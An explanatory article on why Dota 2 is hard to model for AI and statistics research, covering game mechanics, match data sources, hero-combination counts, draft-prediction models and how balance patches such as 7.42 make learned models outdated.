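# Dota 2 as a research testbed: why a team game with frequent balance patches is hard to model

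## How Dota 2 works and why researchers use it

Dota 2 is a free online video game in which two teams of five players try to destroy the main building in each other's base. The American company Valve released it in 2013 as the successor to Defense of the Ancients, which fans had built inside Warcraft III, and has kept changing the rules ever since. It still has a very large player base. 2game.info's *Dota 2に大型パッチ7.42 基本体力が200に増え、アイテム3つが消える* (2026), a Japanese news article, reports 563,116 simultaneous players on 19 November 2026, about two hours after a large update.

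Some AI researchers train programs, called agents, to play Dota 2. Others build statistical models of its players, using records of past matches to predict, for example, which team will win or which character a player will choose next. Both agents and statistical models become unreliable after an update because they have learned what characters and equipment are worth under the old rules. When Valve changes the rules, players also change how they play in order to win. How badly an update damages a model depends on how the parts of the game interact, and most of those parts appear in a single match.

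### A match from start to finish

A match begins with the draft, in which players choose their heroes. A hero is a playable character with its own statistics and at least four abilities, such as a spell that heals teammates or one that briefly stops an enemy from acting. No two players in a match can have the same hero, and nobody can switch after the draft. The esports.net guide *Dota 2 Hero List* counted 127 heroes in December 2025, while 2game.info counted changes to 128 heroes in Valve's notes for the November 2026 update, so the current total is either 127 or 128.

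In the modes most of the public plays, people choose their own heroes. Professionals use Captain's Mode, which *Off The Beaten Lane* (Cook, Summerville and Colton, 2017) explains for AI researchers new to the game. One captain per team picks heroes for all five players and also bans heroes so that neither team can play them. The captains choose in a fixed order, so each choice is partly a response to the previous one. Professionals often bring pages of notes, called "drafting bibles", to tournaments. These cover opponents' strategies, prepared drafts, and which heroes have worked well together or against each other.

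The players then enter a map with the two bases in opposite corners and three paths, called lanes, between them. Creeps, which are weak computer-controlled soldiers, march down each lane from both ends and fight where they meet. Towers along the lanes attack any enemy who comes near. A team has to destroy the towers in a lane, from the outermost inward, before it can reach the Ancient, the building whose loss ends the match. The number of towers each team has left is therefore a rough measure of who is ahead.

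Heroes start weak, with a single ability at level one. Experience points, which come mostly from kills, raise a hero's level to a maximum of 30 and unlock or improve abilities. Heroes also receive a small amount of gold automatically, but most gold comes from killing creeps and enemy heroes and from destroying buildings. Only the hero who lands the final blow on a creep gets the gold for it, so players compete to time that blow even in the quiet opening minutes.

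Players spend gold on items, which change what a hero can do, and assemble the better ones from cheaper parts. For example, Valve added an item called Consecrated Wraps in version 7.41. According to the esports site Hawk Live, it requires a Vitality Booster (1,000 gold), a Shawl (450), a Crown (450) and a recipe (700), for a total of 2,600 gold. The finished item adds health, magic resistance and attributes. It also charges up over nine seconds, and when an enemy hero next hits its owner, it creates a barrier that absorbs up to 360 damage. Any hero can buy any item, but whether a purchase makes sense depends on the hero, the opponents and how long the match has lasted.

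Players cannot give gold to one another, so a team must decide who gets most of it, and this division gives rise to roles. The carry collects resources for a long stretch and, if all goes well, becomes strong enough to decide the match. A support uses abilities that matter early, protects the carry, and makes do with fewer resources. Pedrassoli Chitayat, Block and colleagues (2023) point out in *Beyond the Meta* that the community invented these roles and the game does not label them, so researchers have to infer which role a player had. Demediuk and colleagues, whose work they review, did this by clustering players according to the order in which they upgraded their abilities and where they moved on the map.

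A team sees only what its own heroes, creeps and buildings can see, so much of the map is hidden at any moment. Players can extend their team's view with observer wards, cheap invisible devices that reveal the area around them for a few minutes. The supply of wards is limited, and opponents can destroy any they find, so players look for spots that are useful but hard to predict. Cook and colleagues note that professional teams study where particular opponents like to place their wards. An agent therefore has to act on guesses about where its five opponents are and what they intend.

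Players divide a match into an early, a middle and a late game. In the early game, the carries gather resources while supports guard them or cross the map to harass the other side's carries. In the middle game, some heroes become strong enough to control the pace of the match, and heroes group together to take towers or force fights. By the late game, most heroes own their important items, and a fight involving all ten can decide the match. A dead hero returns after a delay, which late in the match may be long enough for the other team to reach the Ancient. Cook and colleagues call the late game much less predictable, partly because many matches end before reaching it, so players get less practice at it. Matches usually last 20 to 45 minutes, according to *Characterizing disruptions in online gaming behavior following software patches* (Zhang and Keegan, 2022), though some run well over.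 The deciding game of the August 2026 International, Valve's yearly championship, lasted about an hour, according to *Team Spirit Outlasts Team Vision 3-2 to Win The International 2026* (Kicevski, 2026).

### Patches and the meta

Valve changes the game through patches, which alter its rules, numbers or content and which players must install to keep playing online. A change that makes a hero or item stronger is a buff, and one that makes it weaker is a nerf. Hawk Live's list of changes in version 7.41 includes both among the cheaper items. Chainmail got a small buff when its price fell from 550 gold to 500. Cloak, which protects against magic, got a nerf when its price rose from 800 gold to 900 and its magic resistance fell from 20 percent to 18.

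Patches vary greatly in size. A major patch changes hundreds of elements, such as item prices and how long a player must wait before reusing an ability. The latest, 7.42, came out on 18 November 2026. Adam (2026), in *Dota 2 Patch 7.42*, reported that Valve adjusted almost all the heroes and raised every hero's base health from 120 to 200. A letter after the number marks a smaller follow-up. Patch 7.42a arrived within a week, and Zouhoum (2026), in *Dota 2*, describes it as mainly fixes for server crashes, faulty interactions between spells, and the behaviour of some units, items and heroes. Even these fixes can matter to a model, because a bug that players have learned to exploit is in practice one of the game's rules.

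The other half of the problem is the meta, which is the set of heroes, items and strategies that players currently favour because they believe these win. Valve doesn't write it down, so players work it out by experimenting, copying professionals and arguing online. It holds only for the game's current numerical settings, and Valve designs many patches to change it. According to Cook and colleagues, the company strengthens what players neglect and weakens what they overuse. Pedrassoli Chitayat and colleagues add that it also wants to keep the game from going stale.

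A patch can therefore affect heroes that Valve did not change. In an example from Cook and colleagues, Valve strengthens an item, which makes a hero who relies on it stronger. More people then pick that hero, so a second hero whose main use is to defeat the first becomes more valuable. Some effects are obvious on the first day, such as a more expensive item being harder to buy, but chains like this one may take weeks to show.

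Suppose a model has learned from a million matches that teams with a certain hero win 54 percent of the time, and Valve then weakens the hero's best ability. The estimate is wrong as soon as the change takes effect. It becomes more outdated over the following weeks as skilled players drop the hero, opponents stop buying the items that countered it, and players return to heroes that it used to counter. The hero's identification number in the data hasn't changed, so the model receives the same input as before and makes the same prediction.

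Cook and colleagues write that after a patch, existing match archives and the systems researchers trained on them no longer represent the game as people play it. Many researchers have dealt with this by using only matches from a short period. Pedrassoli Chitayat and colleagues observe that much of the literature on competitive games does this and largely ignores how quickly the resulting models become outdated. Restricting the dates makes for a cleaner experiment, but it cannot show how well the model will perform on later matches.

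### What researchers can collect

Despite these difficulties, researchers use Dota 2 mostly for its data. Valve runs a web interface that lets outside programs request the record of a match. According to Team Fortress Wiki's volunteer-written page *WebAPI/GetMatchDetails*, the record includes each player's hero, items, kills, deaths, and gold and experience per minute; the match's winner, starting time and length; the state of the towers; and, in Captain's Mode, the order of picks and bans. A companion page, *WebAPI/GetMatchHistoryBySequenceNum*, describes a call that returns matches in the order Valve recorded them, so a program can start at any sequence number and work forward without choosing particular players or teams.

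The list of fields contains no version number, so a researcher has to compare the starting time of each match with the dates of Valve's patches. These dates are easy to find, along with an itemised account of each update. Zhang and Keegan took theirs from Liquipedia, a community wiki that copies Valve's patch notes into a consistent format. Social scientists can study few other settings that have both a dated list of every official rule change and a record of what millions of people did before and after each one.

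Most academic work does not take its data directly from Valve's interface. OpenDota, an open-source project that started in 2015 under the name YASP, collects match records, offers free statistics, and lets users query professional matches. It has also released bulk archives. *All Matches from March 2016* (Cui, Chung and Hanson-Holtry, 2017), the largest, covers the five years up to March 2016 despite its title and holds 1,191,768,403 matches. Only some of these are "parsed", meaning that software has extracted details from the match recording that are missing from the summary. An earlier OpenDota release had about 3.5 million parsed matches, all from 2015.

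Releases on that scale matter because downloading matches one at a time is slow. OpenDota's interface was still in service in June 2026, when Apify's *OpenDota Dota 2 Pro Matches Scraper*, a commercial tool built on it, gave the free limit as roughly 60 calls a minute. DeepBlueCoding's *getting started*, a guide to another such tool, gives the same figure and a daily limit of 2,000 calls, which paying users can exceed. At one match per call, a free user would need more than 1,600 years to download what the 2016 archive contains. The archive ends more than ten years before the current version of the game, so anyone who wants recent matches in large numbers has to pay, collect them slowly, or do both.

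Replays contain more detail than match records. A replay is a file from which the game can reconstruct a match moment by moment, including every hero's movement and every ward's position. Cook and colleagues note that replays are publicly available and that researchers can work out from them which heroes each team could see at any time. That information is valuable for modeling decisions because it lets researchers separate what a player knew from what was true. Valve provides replays, and DotaFlow, a small independent site, keeps a free archive of replay files with summaries.

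Professional matches are the most closely documented, and companies sell data about them. GRID, for example, advertises live feeds of drafts, item timings and ward placements from the major tournaments. Professionals also play seriously and adapt quickly, which makes them good subjects, but they play few matches. Cook and colleagues estimated that even late in the life of a patch, a researcher might have a few thousand professional matches, and only a few dozen for a single team. The count starts again with each new patch. Team Spirit won The International in August 2026, and by late November the records of that final described an outdated version of the game.

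Another advantage of Dota 2 for researchers is that every hero is free to every player from the start. In League of Legends, its main rival, players have to acquire characters before they can use them. If a patch there strengthens a character and few people pick it, researchers can't tell from the match record whether players doubt its strength or don't own it. Zhang and Keegan chose Dota 2 because ownership cannot explain changes in picks after a patch, whether or not Valve altered the hero.

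Researchers who want to build agents need a way to control heroes with code. Dota 2 comes with computer-controlled players, or bots, which Valve's programmers wrote. An old release note, Valve's *Product Update*, lists changes to these bots, including added information about roles and lanes for every hero and a greater likelihood of attacking late in the match "when they are feeling indecisive". Valve has also provided a scripting interface, in the programming language Lua, that lets outsiders replace the bots' decisions with their own. A script reads what its team can see and returns orders to move, attack, cast a spell or buy something. OpenAI Five, the company OpenAI's team of agents that beat professional players, acted in the game through this interface.

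Patches can make bot scripts outdated, just as they do models. Patch 7.42 removed three items, Javelin, Helm of the Overlord and Khanda, so a bot scripted to buy a Javelin can no longer do so. A group planning to train agents today should test whether the interface handles the newest heroes and rules before committing to it, because an earlier project's success on an older version doesn't show that the interface works with the current one.

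### What the records leave out

Player skill is the most awkward omission. The 2016 archive has a separate file that sorts matches into normal, high and very high skill, but Zhang and Keegan found no such labels before May 2015, so seven of the eleven patches in their study had none. Reconstructing the missing ratings would have taken a lot of computation and been hard to check, so they reported results for all players together. This average may hide the differences between skill groups that a researcher wants to study. If experts abandon a weakened hero in two days and beginners take a month, the combined curve shows a slow drift that matches neither group's behavior.

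Players can also hide their match data from public view. A researcher can then see that somebody played a certain hero but cannot link that match to the same person's other matches. This hardly matters for questions about the whole population, but it excludes these players from studies of how individuals learn a new version, and they may well differ from the players who remain.

Some public datasets also cover a much narrower range of matches than their size suggests. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Dota2 Games Results* (2016) contains 102,944 matches, enough to train a classifier, but all of them were played within two hours on 13 August 2016. A model can score well on held-out matches from that set without being tested on changed rules or on matches from another day.

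The hardest limit is on experiments. Valve does not publish Dota 2's source code, so nobody outside the company can inspect the exact rules of combat or change one number while keeping the rest fixed. Valve also moves all players to each new version together, so a researcher cannot keep a few thousand of them on last month's game as a control group, and an agent's performance on an old version is difficult to measure again once that version is gone. Cook and colleagues suggested a partial workaround, which was to build a simple simulator of the game's combat, feed it recorded fights from before a patch, and apply the new numbers. Basic AI agents would take over where events diverge from the recording, for instance when a hero who originally died now survives. They expected the tool to reveal surface effects, such as a weaker spell or a better item, but doubted that it would show much about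 a hero's standing in the game as a whole.

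## How heroes and items multiply the cases a model must cover

Valve gives exact numbers for every ability in Dota 2, such as its damage and range. How much a hero helps a team cannot be worked out from these numbers alone, because many abilities depend on what other players bring to the match. A model that predicts winners therefore has to learn about combinations of heroes as well as single heroes, and there are far more combinations than anyone can observe.

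### What an ability is worth

Most hero abilities use mana, a pool of magical energy that refills slowly. A hero called Anti-Mage destroys some of an opponent's mana. Most opponents can then cast fewer spells, but Medusa is also much easier to kill, because her ability to survive depends entirely on how much mana she has, as Chen, Xu and colleagues (2018) explain in *Modeling Game Avatar Synergy and Opposition through Embedding*. The harm Anti-Mage's ability does therefore depends on which hero he uses it against.

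Allies matter as much as enemies. In another of Chen and colleagues' examples, Naix deals heavy damage but struggles to reach his targets, while Clockwerk can carry him to an enemy but does little damage himself. Largo, a hero added in December 2025, depends even more on the heroes around him. According to Kicevski (2025), he can give allies damage, healing or speed, and can remove magical effects from allies and enemies. Extra damage does the most for an ally who attacks often, and removing effects is useful only when someone has applied one worth removing.

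Items add to these dependencies. Diffusal Blade is a weapon that burns mana when its owner hits an enemy, so any hero can buy a version of Anti-Mage's advantage. Phantom Lancer fights alongside illusions, which are copies of himself that also attack. Until version 7.40, the illusions' hits burned mana too, so the weapon was far more useful to him than to a hero who attacks alone. Valve stopped illusions from burning mana in that version, and the esports site GosuGamers expected this item change to substantially affect heroes such as Phantom Lancer and Medusa.

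A hero's value also depends on how long the match lasts. Chen and colleagues describe a player with the last pick against a team that included Anti-Mage, a carry who is strongest late in a match. Their model recommended Ursa. One of the three experienced players they consulted liked the choice because Ursa could help finish the match before Anti-Mage reached full strength.

### Counting the line-ups

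A line-up here means the five heroes on one side and the five on the other. There are C(*n*,5) ways to choose the first team's five heroes from *n*, and C(*n*−5,5) ways to choose the second team's five from the remaining *n*−5. The number of line-ups is therefore C(*n*,5) × C(*n*−5,5).

| Heroes available | Possible line-ups | Pairs of heroes |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 4,900,896 | 136 |
| 117 | about 2.2 × 10^16 | 6,786 |
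| 127 | about 5.3 × 10^16 | 8,001 |
| 128 | about 5.7 × 10^16 | 8,128 |

OpenAI Five trained on a version of the game with 17 heroes, which kept the problem small. Adding one hero to a pool of 127 creates about 4.5 × 10^15 more possible line-ups. The 1.19 billion matches in OpenDota's 2016 archive would cover only about one in 44 million of the line-ups possible with 127 heroes, even if every match had a different one.

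Players choose items as well as heroes, and each hero can carry six main items. If each player picks six different items from a shortlist of twenty, there are 38,760 possible sets per hero. With ten players choosing independently, the same ten heroes could finish a match with more than 10^45 different combinations of items. Most of these would make little sense, and good players settle on a few sensible sets, but a model has to learn which sets are sensible against which opponents.

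Valve has sometimes increased the count by giving heroes variants, called facets, for players to choose from. With two facets per hero, each line-up of ten heroes would have 2^10, or 1,024, versions. Valve removed facets in version 7.41, which PCGamesN's *A huge new Dota 2 patch U-turns* (2026) called a reversal of one of the game's biggest additions in years. The same patch simplified innate abilities, which heroes have without learning them. Some had grown stronger as a player improved the hero's other abilities. Hawk Live's *Patch 7.41 for Dota 2 has been released* reports that these now give a fixed bonus or grow with the hero's level, so a model has fewer interactions to learn within a single hero.

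### One strength per hero

The simplest way to deal with so many line-ups is to ignore combinations. Give each hero *i* a single number *w*ᵢ for its strength and add up the five numbers on each team. If *d* is team A's total minus team B's total, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*))

If the two teams' hero strengths add up to the same total, each team has a 50 percent chance of winning. The further A's total is ahead, the closer its chance gets to 100 percent. Statisticians call this a generalised Bradley–Terry model. It needs only one number per hero, or 127 in all, and fitting it means finding the strengths that best explain recorded results.

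The model's weakness is that a hero adds the same amount to *d* in every match. Anti-Mage adds no more against Medusa than against any other hero, and Clockwerk adds no more with Naix on his team than with any other ally. The model can fail badly as a result, as it does for three imaginary heroes whose win rates resemble rock-paper-scissors, except that the favored hero doesn't always win. Each cell in the table gives the chance that the row hero beats the column hero.

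| | against Rock | against Paper | against Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | – | 40% | 60% |
| Paper | 60% | – | 40% |
| Scissors | 40% | 60% | – |

Paper usually beats Rock and Rock usually beats Scissors, so a model that gives each hero one strength number must rate Paper above Rock and Rock above Scissors. That puts Paper above Scissors, but Scissors usually beats Paper. No three numbers fit all three results, so the best the model can do is make the strengths equal and predict 50 percent every time. Average win rates wouldn't show which hero beats which either, because each hero wins half its games overall. Mathematicians call such a cycle intransitive.

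A counter need not form a cycle. If Anti-Mage were average against everyone except Medusa, one strength would still misstate that match-up. The remedy is the same in both cases, which is to add terms for pairs:

*d* = (difference in strengths) + (difference in synergies) + (sum of counters)

Synergy is a number *s*ᵢⱼ for two heroes on the same team, positive if they do better together than expected from their separate strengths. A counter *c*ᵢⱼ measures hero *i*'s advantage against hero *j*, so *c*ⱼᵢ is its negative. In the table above, setting the counter for Paper against Rock to 0.405 gives 60 percent, and the same value works for the other two winning match-ups.

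This accuracy requires 8,001 synergies and 8,001 counters for the 127 heroes, on top of their 127 strengths. Every match contains 20 pairs of allies and 25 pairs of opponents, so if all heroes were equally popular, each pair of allies would appear about 2,500 times in a million matches, and each pair of opponents about 3,100 times. A win rate measured over 2,500 matches has a standard error of one percentage point.

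That is large compared with the effects themselves. *Searching Beyond the Data* (Segan, Pysher and colleagues, 2026) measured pair effects in Heroes of the Storm, a similar five-against-five game with 90 heroes, and found a standard deviation of about 1.7 percentage points for synergies and about 1.1 for counters. If Dota 2's effects are of a similar size, a million matches would be barely enough to estimate a typical counter, and many pairs would appear far less often than the average because real players rarely choose some heroes. Each of the 333,375 three-hero combinations would appear about 60 times, giving a standard error of more than six points. Halving any of these errors takes four times as many matches.

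Modeling cycles takes more data than modeling a simple ranking. In simulations of rock-paper-scissors games, *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) reports that estimates of how cyclic a game is took longer to settle when the cycles were strong. When one ranking explains every result, a match between any two players also helps estimate how each compares with the rest, but it helps much less in a cyclic game.

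### What the interaction terms add

Models of drafts usually receive only the heroes' identities, through one-hot encoding, which represents each hero as a list of zeros with a single one at the position of its identity number. This list doesn't show whether two heroes have similar abilities. A factorization machine avoids estimating every pair of heroes separately by learning a short list of numbers for each hero and combining two heroes' lists to compute their interaction. Each match involving a hero improves that hero's list, so the model can estimate the effect of a pair even if the two heroes have rarely appeared in the same match.

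*Performance of Machine Learning Algorithms in Predicting Game Outcome from Drafts in Dota 2* (Semenov, Romov and colleagues, 2017) compared four methods of predicting the winner from the draft. A factorization machine did better than the other three, which included logistic regression, a method that gives each hero a fixed weight. Chen and colleagues then used part of the same data, 3,056,596 matches from February and March 2016 between players of normal skill, to build a model that learns a list of numbers for each hero and two grids of numbers. One grid converts a pair of lists into a synergy, and the other converts it into a counter.

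The later *NeuralAC* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) separates the two further. It gives each hero one list for cooperation, a second for its strengths against opponents and a third for its weaknesses. Small neural networks turn these lists into scores for each pair. Gu and colleagues tested the model on 800,000 matches from 2015 and 580,270 from 2018, and also removed the synergy and counter parts in turn. The table gives results as AUC, which measures how well a model ranks won matches above lost ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 2016 row comes from Chen and colleagues, and the other two come from Gu and colleagues.

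| Matches | No pair terms | Synergies only | Counters only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.633 | 0.644 | 0.653 | 0.662 |
| 2016 | 0.688 | – | – | 0.714 |
| 2018 | 0.612 | 0.620 | 0.633 | 0.641 |

Interaction terms added between 0.027 and 0.030 in all three sets, a modest but consistent gain. The share of winners that Gu and colleagues' model predicted correctly rose from 59.6 to 61.6 percent on the 2015 matches and from 57.8 to 60.1 percent on the 2018 matches. Most of the gap between rows comes from differences in the matches rather than the models, so it makes sense to compare models only on the same matches. Yashkov, Romov and colleagues, in *Applications of Machine Learning in DOTA2*, report AUCs from 0.66 to 0.70 depending on the players' skill, with the draft explaining more about the result at normal skill than at very high skill.

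Counters helped more than synergies in both years. Segan and colleagues found that synergies varied more in Heroes of the Storm, so the balance may differ between games, though the two groups measured different things with different models. In one Dota 2 match that Gu and colleagues examined, the losing team was slightly ahead on individual strength and synergy, but the winners, who included Spectre and Pudge, had a counter score of 3.56 against 2.25. The formula gives the winners a 78 percent chance when it includes all the scores, and a little under half when it leaves out the counters. Gu and colleagues chose this match as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often counters matter this much.

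The learned scores also make sense to people who know the game. In Gu and colleagues' 2018 data, Juggernaut, who hits hard at close range, had cooperation scores of 0.60 with Lion and 0.63 with Rubick, who can both stun an enemy from a distance. His score with Faceless Void, another close-range fighter, was 0.09. Zeus and Lion rely on magic and scored zero against Pudge, who resists it. The model received no information about range or magic resistance and learned these relations from match results. Chen and colleagues asked ten players to rate pairs of heroes, and the ratings correlated with their model's scores at 0.85 for synergy and 0.74 for counters. But they had picked pairs with clear relationships, which made the test easier than one using random pairs.

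It is less clear whether trios and larger groups matter. Chen and colleagues tried boosted decision trees, which can represent interactions among any number of heroes, and got an AUC of 0.701, below the pair model's 0.714. They suggest that trees may need much more data to learn complicated combinations, which fits the arithmetic above. Yashkov and colleagues describe a contest in which 650 people predicted winners from the first five minutes of play. The winning entry used logistic regression with hand-added features for selected pairs and trios of heroes. Yashkov and colleagues warn that such features easily lead to overfitting, where a model learns accidents of its training data. A few trios probably matter, but they are hard to find among hundreds of thousands.

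Models that predict the winner from hero choices alone get about 60 percent accuracy when trained on large datasets. *Using SHAP to visualize Pre-Match Outcome Prediction in Dota 2* (Losada-Rodríguez, Castillo and colleagues, 2025) reports 98 percent from 4,500 matches, less than a hundredth of the data those models used. With 127 heroes, the average pair of allies would appear in only about 11 of those matches. It is more likely that information about the results leaked into the inputs or the test set than that the model found a real pattern missed in the larger datasets.

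### Most line-ups never occur

Counting line-ups arguably exaggerates the problem, because people don't draft at random. They want a carry and some supports, they copy what works, and they leave most of the 5.3 × 10^16 possible line-ups unplayed. A model that is wrong about teams with five carries loses almost no overall accuracy, because almost nobody drafts such teams.

The results above support part of this reply. The model without pair terms achieves 79 to 88 percent of the best model's lead over chance, depending on the data. Roles may simplify matters further, because a game has far fewer pairs of roles than pairs of heroes. *What Makes a Good Team?* (2019), a study of the mobile game Honor of Kings, found that combinations of two roles were enough to capture the effect of team composition. Its full model predicted the winner 70.4 percent of the time, against 67.7 percent for a model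 that used only information about the players.

Segan and colleagues provide the best evidence that people's habits make the problem smaller. They trained a model on 1.87 million matches of Heroes of the Storm, whose 3.73 million teams could cover at most 8.5 percent of the 44 million possible. Yet 63 percent of the human teams in later matches had already appeared in training. The model also estimated how much advantage a team gained from its particular combination of heroes. In 260,539 later matches, 88 percent of that advantage showed up, whether or not the exact team had appeared in training. The share was no lower for teams containing a rare trio.

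Dota 2 is harder to model than the game Segan and colleagues studied. It has 254 million possible teams of five, nearly six times as many, and they could draw on more than four years of matches with an unchanged set of heroes. But their result shows that a model can evaluate a new team well if it has been trained on the smaller combinations of heroes within that team.

Averages can hide the cases where interactions matter most. *A Generalized Model for Multidimensional Intransitivity* (2024) gives a small example in which a model gets two of eight match-ups wrong because it cannot represent cycles, yet its average accuracy falls by only 0.0208. That loss matters little to someone predicting a thousand ordinary matches, but a captain choosing a hero to beat a particular opponent may need one of the match-ups the model gets wrong. In Heroes of the Storm, the tenth of human teams with the largest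 estimated gains from combination had an estimated advantage of about 10 percentage points. Actual results fell about 1.4 points short of that estimate, so the effect was still large.

Human drafting habits protect a predictor from unfamiliar teams. This protection is weakest when a program chooses the heroes, because a program looking for better drafts has a reason to depart from those habits. Segan and colleagues had a program search for the drafts their model rated highest, and 63 percent of its teams contained a trio that people had used together fewer than 25 times, compared with 5 percent of human teams. One trio, Deathwing, Hogger and Samuro, appeared in 22 percent of the program's teams, although people had used it only 13 times in the training data. In simulated games where the true value of each team was known, errors in the model made the search's results about 1.6 percentage points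 worse.

Interactions also increase how much a model may have to relearn when Valve changes a hero. If the model has only one strength per hero, a change to Anti-Mage makes one number outdated. In the full pair model with 127 heroes, the same change can affect 253 numbers: Anti-Mage's own strength, 126 synergies and 126 counters. A change to an item can affect the same set of numbers for every hero who buys it.

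## What a patch changes

With each balance patch, Valve publishes notes that list the changes by hero and item, usually with the old and new values. These notes are the best evidence of how the game differed before and after a given date. But they don't show which changes matter, because a line about an item's price looks much like a line that alters how every illusion in the game fights. The kind of change is a better guide to how much a model has to relearn.

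### From prices to the map

The simplest changes alter a number. In version 7.40, released on 15 December 2025, Valve raised the cooldown of Heaven's Halberd, an item that briefly stops an enemy from attacking, from 18 seconds to 20. A small change can also have a larger effect than the figure in the patch notes. Hawk Live's *Valve has released Patch 7.41d for Dota 2* lists a price cut from 1,150 gold to 1,100 for the recipe for Dagon, an item that deals magic damage. Players buy the same recipe again for each upgrade, up to level five, so the fully upgraded item became 250 gold cheaper.

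A rework changes what an ability does. Adam reports that version 7.42, released on 18 November 2026, lets Juggernaut attack during Blade Fury, his spinning attack, if he buys an item called Aghanim's Scepter. No old number corresponds to this, so a model can't simply scale its estimate up or down. Some reworks may also change a hero's role. GosuGamers describes how Valve shifted Riki's strength toward the early game in 7.41d, which could make him an aggressive support or a different sort of carry. If players start using him as a support, his earlier matches as a carry will be a poor guide to his value.

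A patch can add heroes and items that have no match history. Version 7.23, released on November 26, 2019 (Fandom, *November 26, 2019 Patch*), added two heroes, including Void Spirit (Valve, *Introducing two new heroes and the 7.23 gameplay update*). A model that uses one-hot encoding has no input for a new hero until someone adds one, and even then it has no matches with that hero to learn from. Data from professional matches can take much longer to appear than data from public ones. Valve released the hero Kez in November 2024 but did not add him to Captain's Mode until version 7.39e, about three weeks after the 2025 International (GosuGamers, 2025). Professional captains therefore could not draft him until almost eleven months after his public release.

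Changes to the economy affect all ten players. Before patch 7.23, each hero received a base income of 91 gold per minute. Valve then gave every player a courier, an animal that carries items from the shop, and replaced the base income with 85 gold per minute while the courier was alive, plus 2 for each level it gained. Killing a courier now reduced its owner's income, so players had a new reason to hunt couriers and protect their own.

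Version 7.40 changed the rewards for helping to kill a hero. If *N* is the victim's total wealth and *k* is the number of heroes sharing the reward, each of them had previously received

60 + 0.037*N* / *k*

and now received

15 + (50 + 0.037*N*) / *k*

One patch changed the formula for assist gold. For a victim worth 10,000 gold, a single helper gets 435 gold instead of 430, but five helpers get 99 each instead of 134, so the group's total falls from 670 to 495. The formula has no hero-specific terms, but the change makes fighting as a full team less profitable, and heroes who rely on assists for their gold lose the most.

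The same patch rearranged the first and third rounds of bans in the Captain's Mode draft. A model trained on earlier drafts to predict a captain's next choice from its place in the sequence would have learned an outdated order.

Valve's April 2023 update, version 7.33, combined several of these changes on a much larger scale. In the announcement reprinted in TechPowerUp's *Valve's DOTA 2 Becomes Jumbo-Sized with New Frontiers Update*, the company listed a map 40 percent bigger, new items, reworked heroes and a new attribute type, known as Universal. Every hero has strength, agility and intelligence. Before the update, one of these was each hero's main attribute, and only that one added to the hero's attack damage. Universal heroes gain damage from all three, but less per point, so items that raise every attribute suit them especially well. After the update, a dataset with three possible values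 for a hero's main attribute needed a fourth, and positions on the old map no longer matched those on the new one.

### How often the rules change

In February 2018 the game's lead developer, known as IceFrog, announced that Valve would replace a few big updates a year with "small patches every 2 weeks on Thursdays". Kotaku's *Valve Will Start Patching Dota 2 Way More Often [UPDATE]* (2018) reported that the trial would last about six months. According to a GosuGamers column that year, Valve kept to the schedule even during tournaments, releasing the patch after Thursday's matches ended. Researchers could predict when the rules would change, but each version gave them only two weeks of matches.

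Valve has since returned to larger and less regular patches. Version 7.40, the third numbered patch of 2025 according to *The Biggest Changes In Dota 2 Patch 7.40 You Need To Know*, came almost seven months after 7.39. Version 7.41 followed in March 2026 (NAVI, *Patch 7.41 is live!*, 2026), and 7.42 came nearly eight months later.

Smaller patches fill these gaps. Dota2ProTracker, a statistics site, counts 117 patches from 7.08, the start of the fortnightly trial, to 7.41e in the summer of 2026, or about one every 27 days over eight and a half years. It classes 34 as major and 83 as minor, but there are also 34 version numbers without a letter suffix from 7.08 to 7.41. The major group therefore seems to include the small fortnightly patches of 2018, which makes its size a poor measure of how often Valve overhauls the game.

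The time between patches also varies widely from the average. Valve issued 7.41a on 28 March 2026 and 7.41b ten days later, then waited 29 days before the next patch. A researcher collecting matches from a single version would have had almost three times as long under 7.41b as under 7.41a.

Tournament schedules only roughly predict when patches will arrive. Kotaku wrote in 2018 that major changes usually came just after big events, which gave teams time to adapt before the next one. But according to PCGamesN, Valve released 7.41 in 2026 as the group stage of a tournament in Birmingham was ending, with the playoffs due that weekend. GosuGamers' *Dota 2 drops Patch 7.41e, Supporter Bundles, Fantasy and Predictions* (2026) reports that Valve released 7.41e two weeks before The International. Anyone training a model to forecast that championship had two weeks of matches played on the version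 in use when it began.

### Version 7.42

Valve's November 2026 update altered practically every hero, so a researcher can't use untouched heroes as a comparison group. In the same update, 2game.info counted changes to 84 items and 83 entries for neutral items, which players obtain without buying them.

One change affects the health of all of them. A hero's health before items is a base amount plus a fixed amount for each point of strength. Along with raising the base, Valve cut the amount per point from 22 to 20, as both 2game.info and Adam report from its notes. For a hero with strength *S*, health therefore changed from

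120 + 22*S*

to

200 + 20*S*

The change in a hero's health is 80 − 2*S*, where *S* is the hero's strength, so heroes with less than 40 strength gained health and those with more lost some.

| Strength | Health before 7.42 | Health in 7.42 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 560 | 600 | +40 |
| 40 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 100 | 2,320 | 2,200 | −120 |

Heroes gain strength during a match, so the same hero can have more health than before the patch at early levels and less at later ones. Ignoring items, a hero who starts with 20 strength and gains 2 per level breaks even at level 11, while one who gains 4 per level does so at level 6. The change also affects which items players should buy, because an item that adds 10 strength now provides 200 health instead of 220, while one that adds health directly provides as much as before.

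After a patch, a hero might win as often as before but win more of the short matches and fewer of the long ones. A label such as "buff" or "nerf" can't describe this change. A model that receives only the heroes' ID numbers can't detect it from that input, because the patch leaves those numbers the same.

In patch 7.42, Valve weakened most spells that deal damage and raised the magic resistance that each point of intelligence gives from 0.1 to 0.125 percent. A hero with 100 intelligence now gets 12.5 percent resistance from it instead of 10. Both changes make spells less effective, and every match played under 7.42 includes both, so a model has to learn their combined effect.

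The same patch introduced Item Potency, a value that determines how strongly certain items work with different kinds of attack. Some items add an effect to their owner's attacks, such as Desolator, which reduces the target's armor, or Eye of Skadi, which slows it. A hero's ordinary attack normally has a potency of 100 percent and an illusion's has 20 percent, so an effect that depends on potency is a fifth as strong when an illusion delivers it. Adam gives 60 percent for Swashbuckle, a series of rapid strikes by the hero Pangolier.

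2game.info reports that, in exchange, Valve let illusions trigger most attack effects, with exceptions such as Skull Basher's. Heroes who fight alongside illusions may gain from some items and lose from others, depending on whether their illusions could already use the effect. If the rule covers Diffusal Blade, Phantom Lancer's illusions can burn mana again after losing that ability in 7.40, though much more weakly. The new value also lets Valve adjust many combinations of heroes and items with one number. For example, raising the illusions' 20 percent to 30 in a future patch would make every affected item 50 percent stronger on every illusion.

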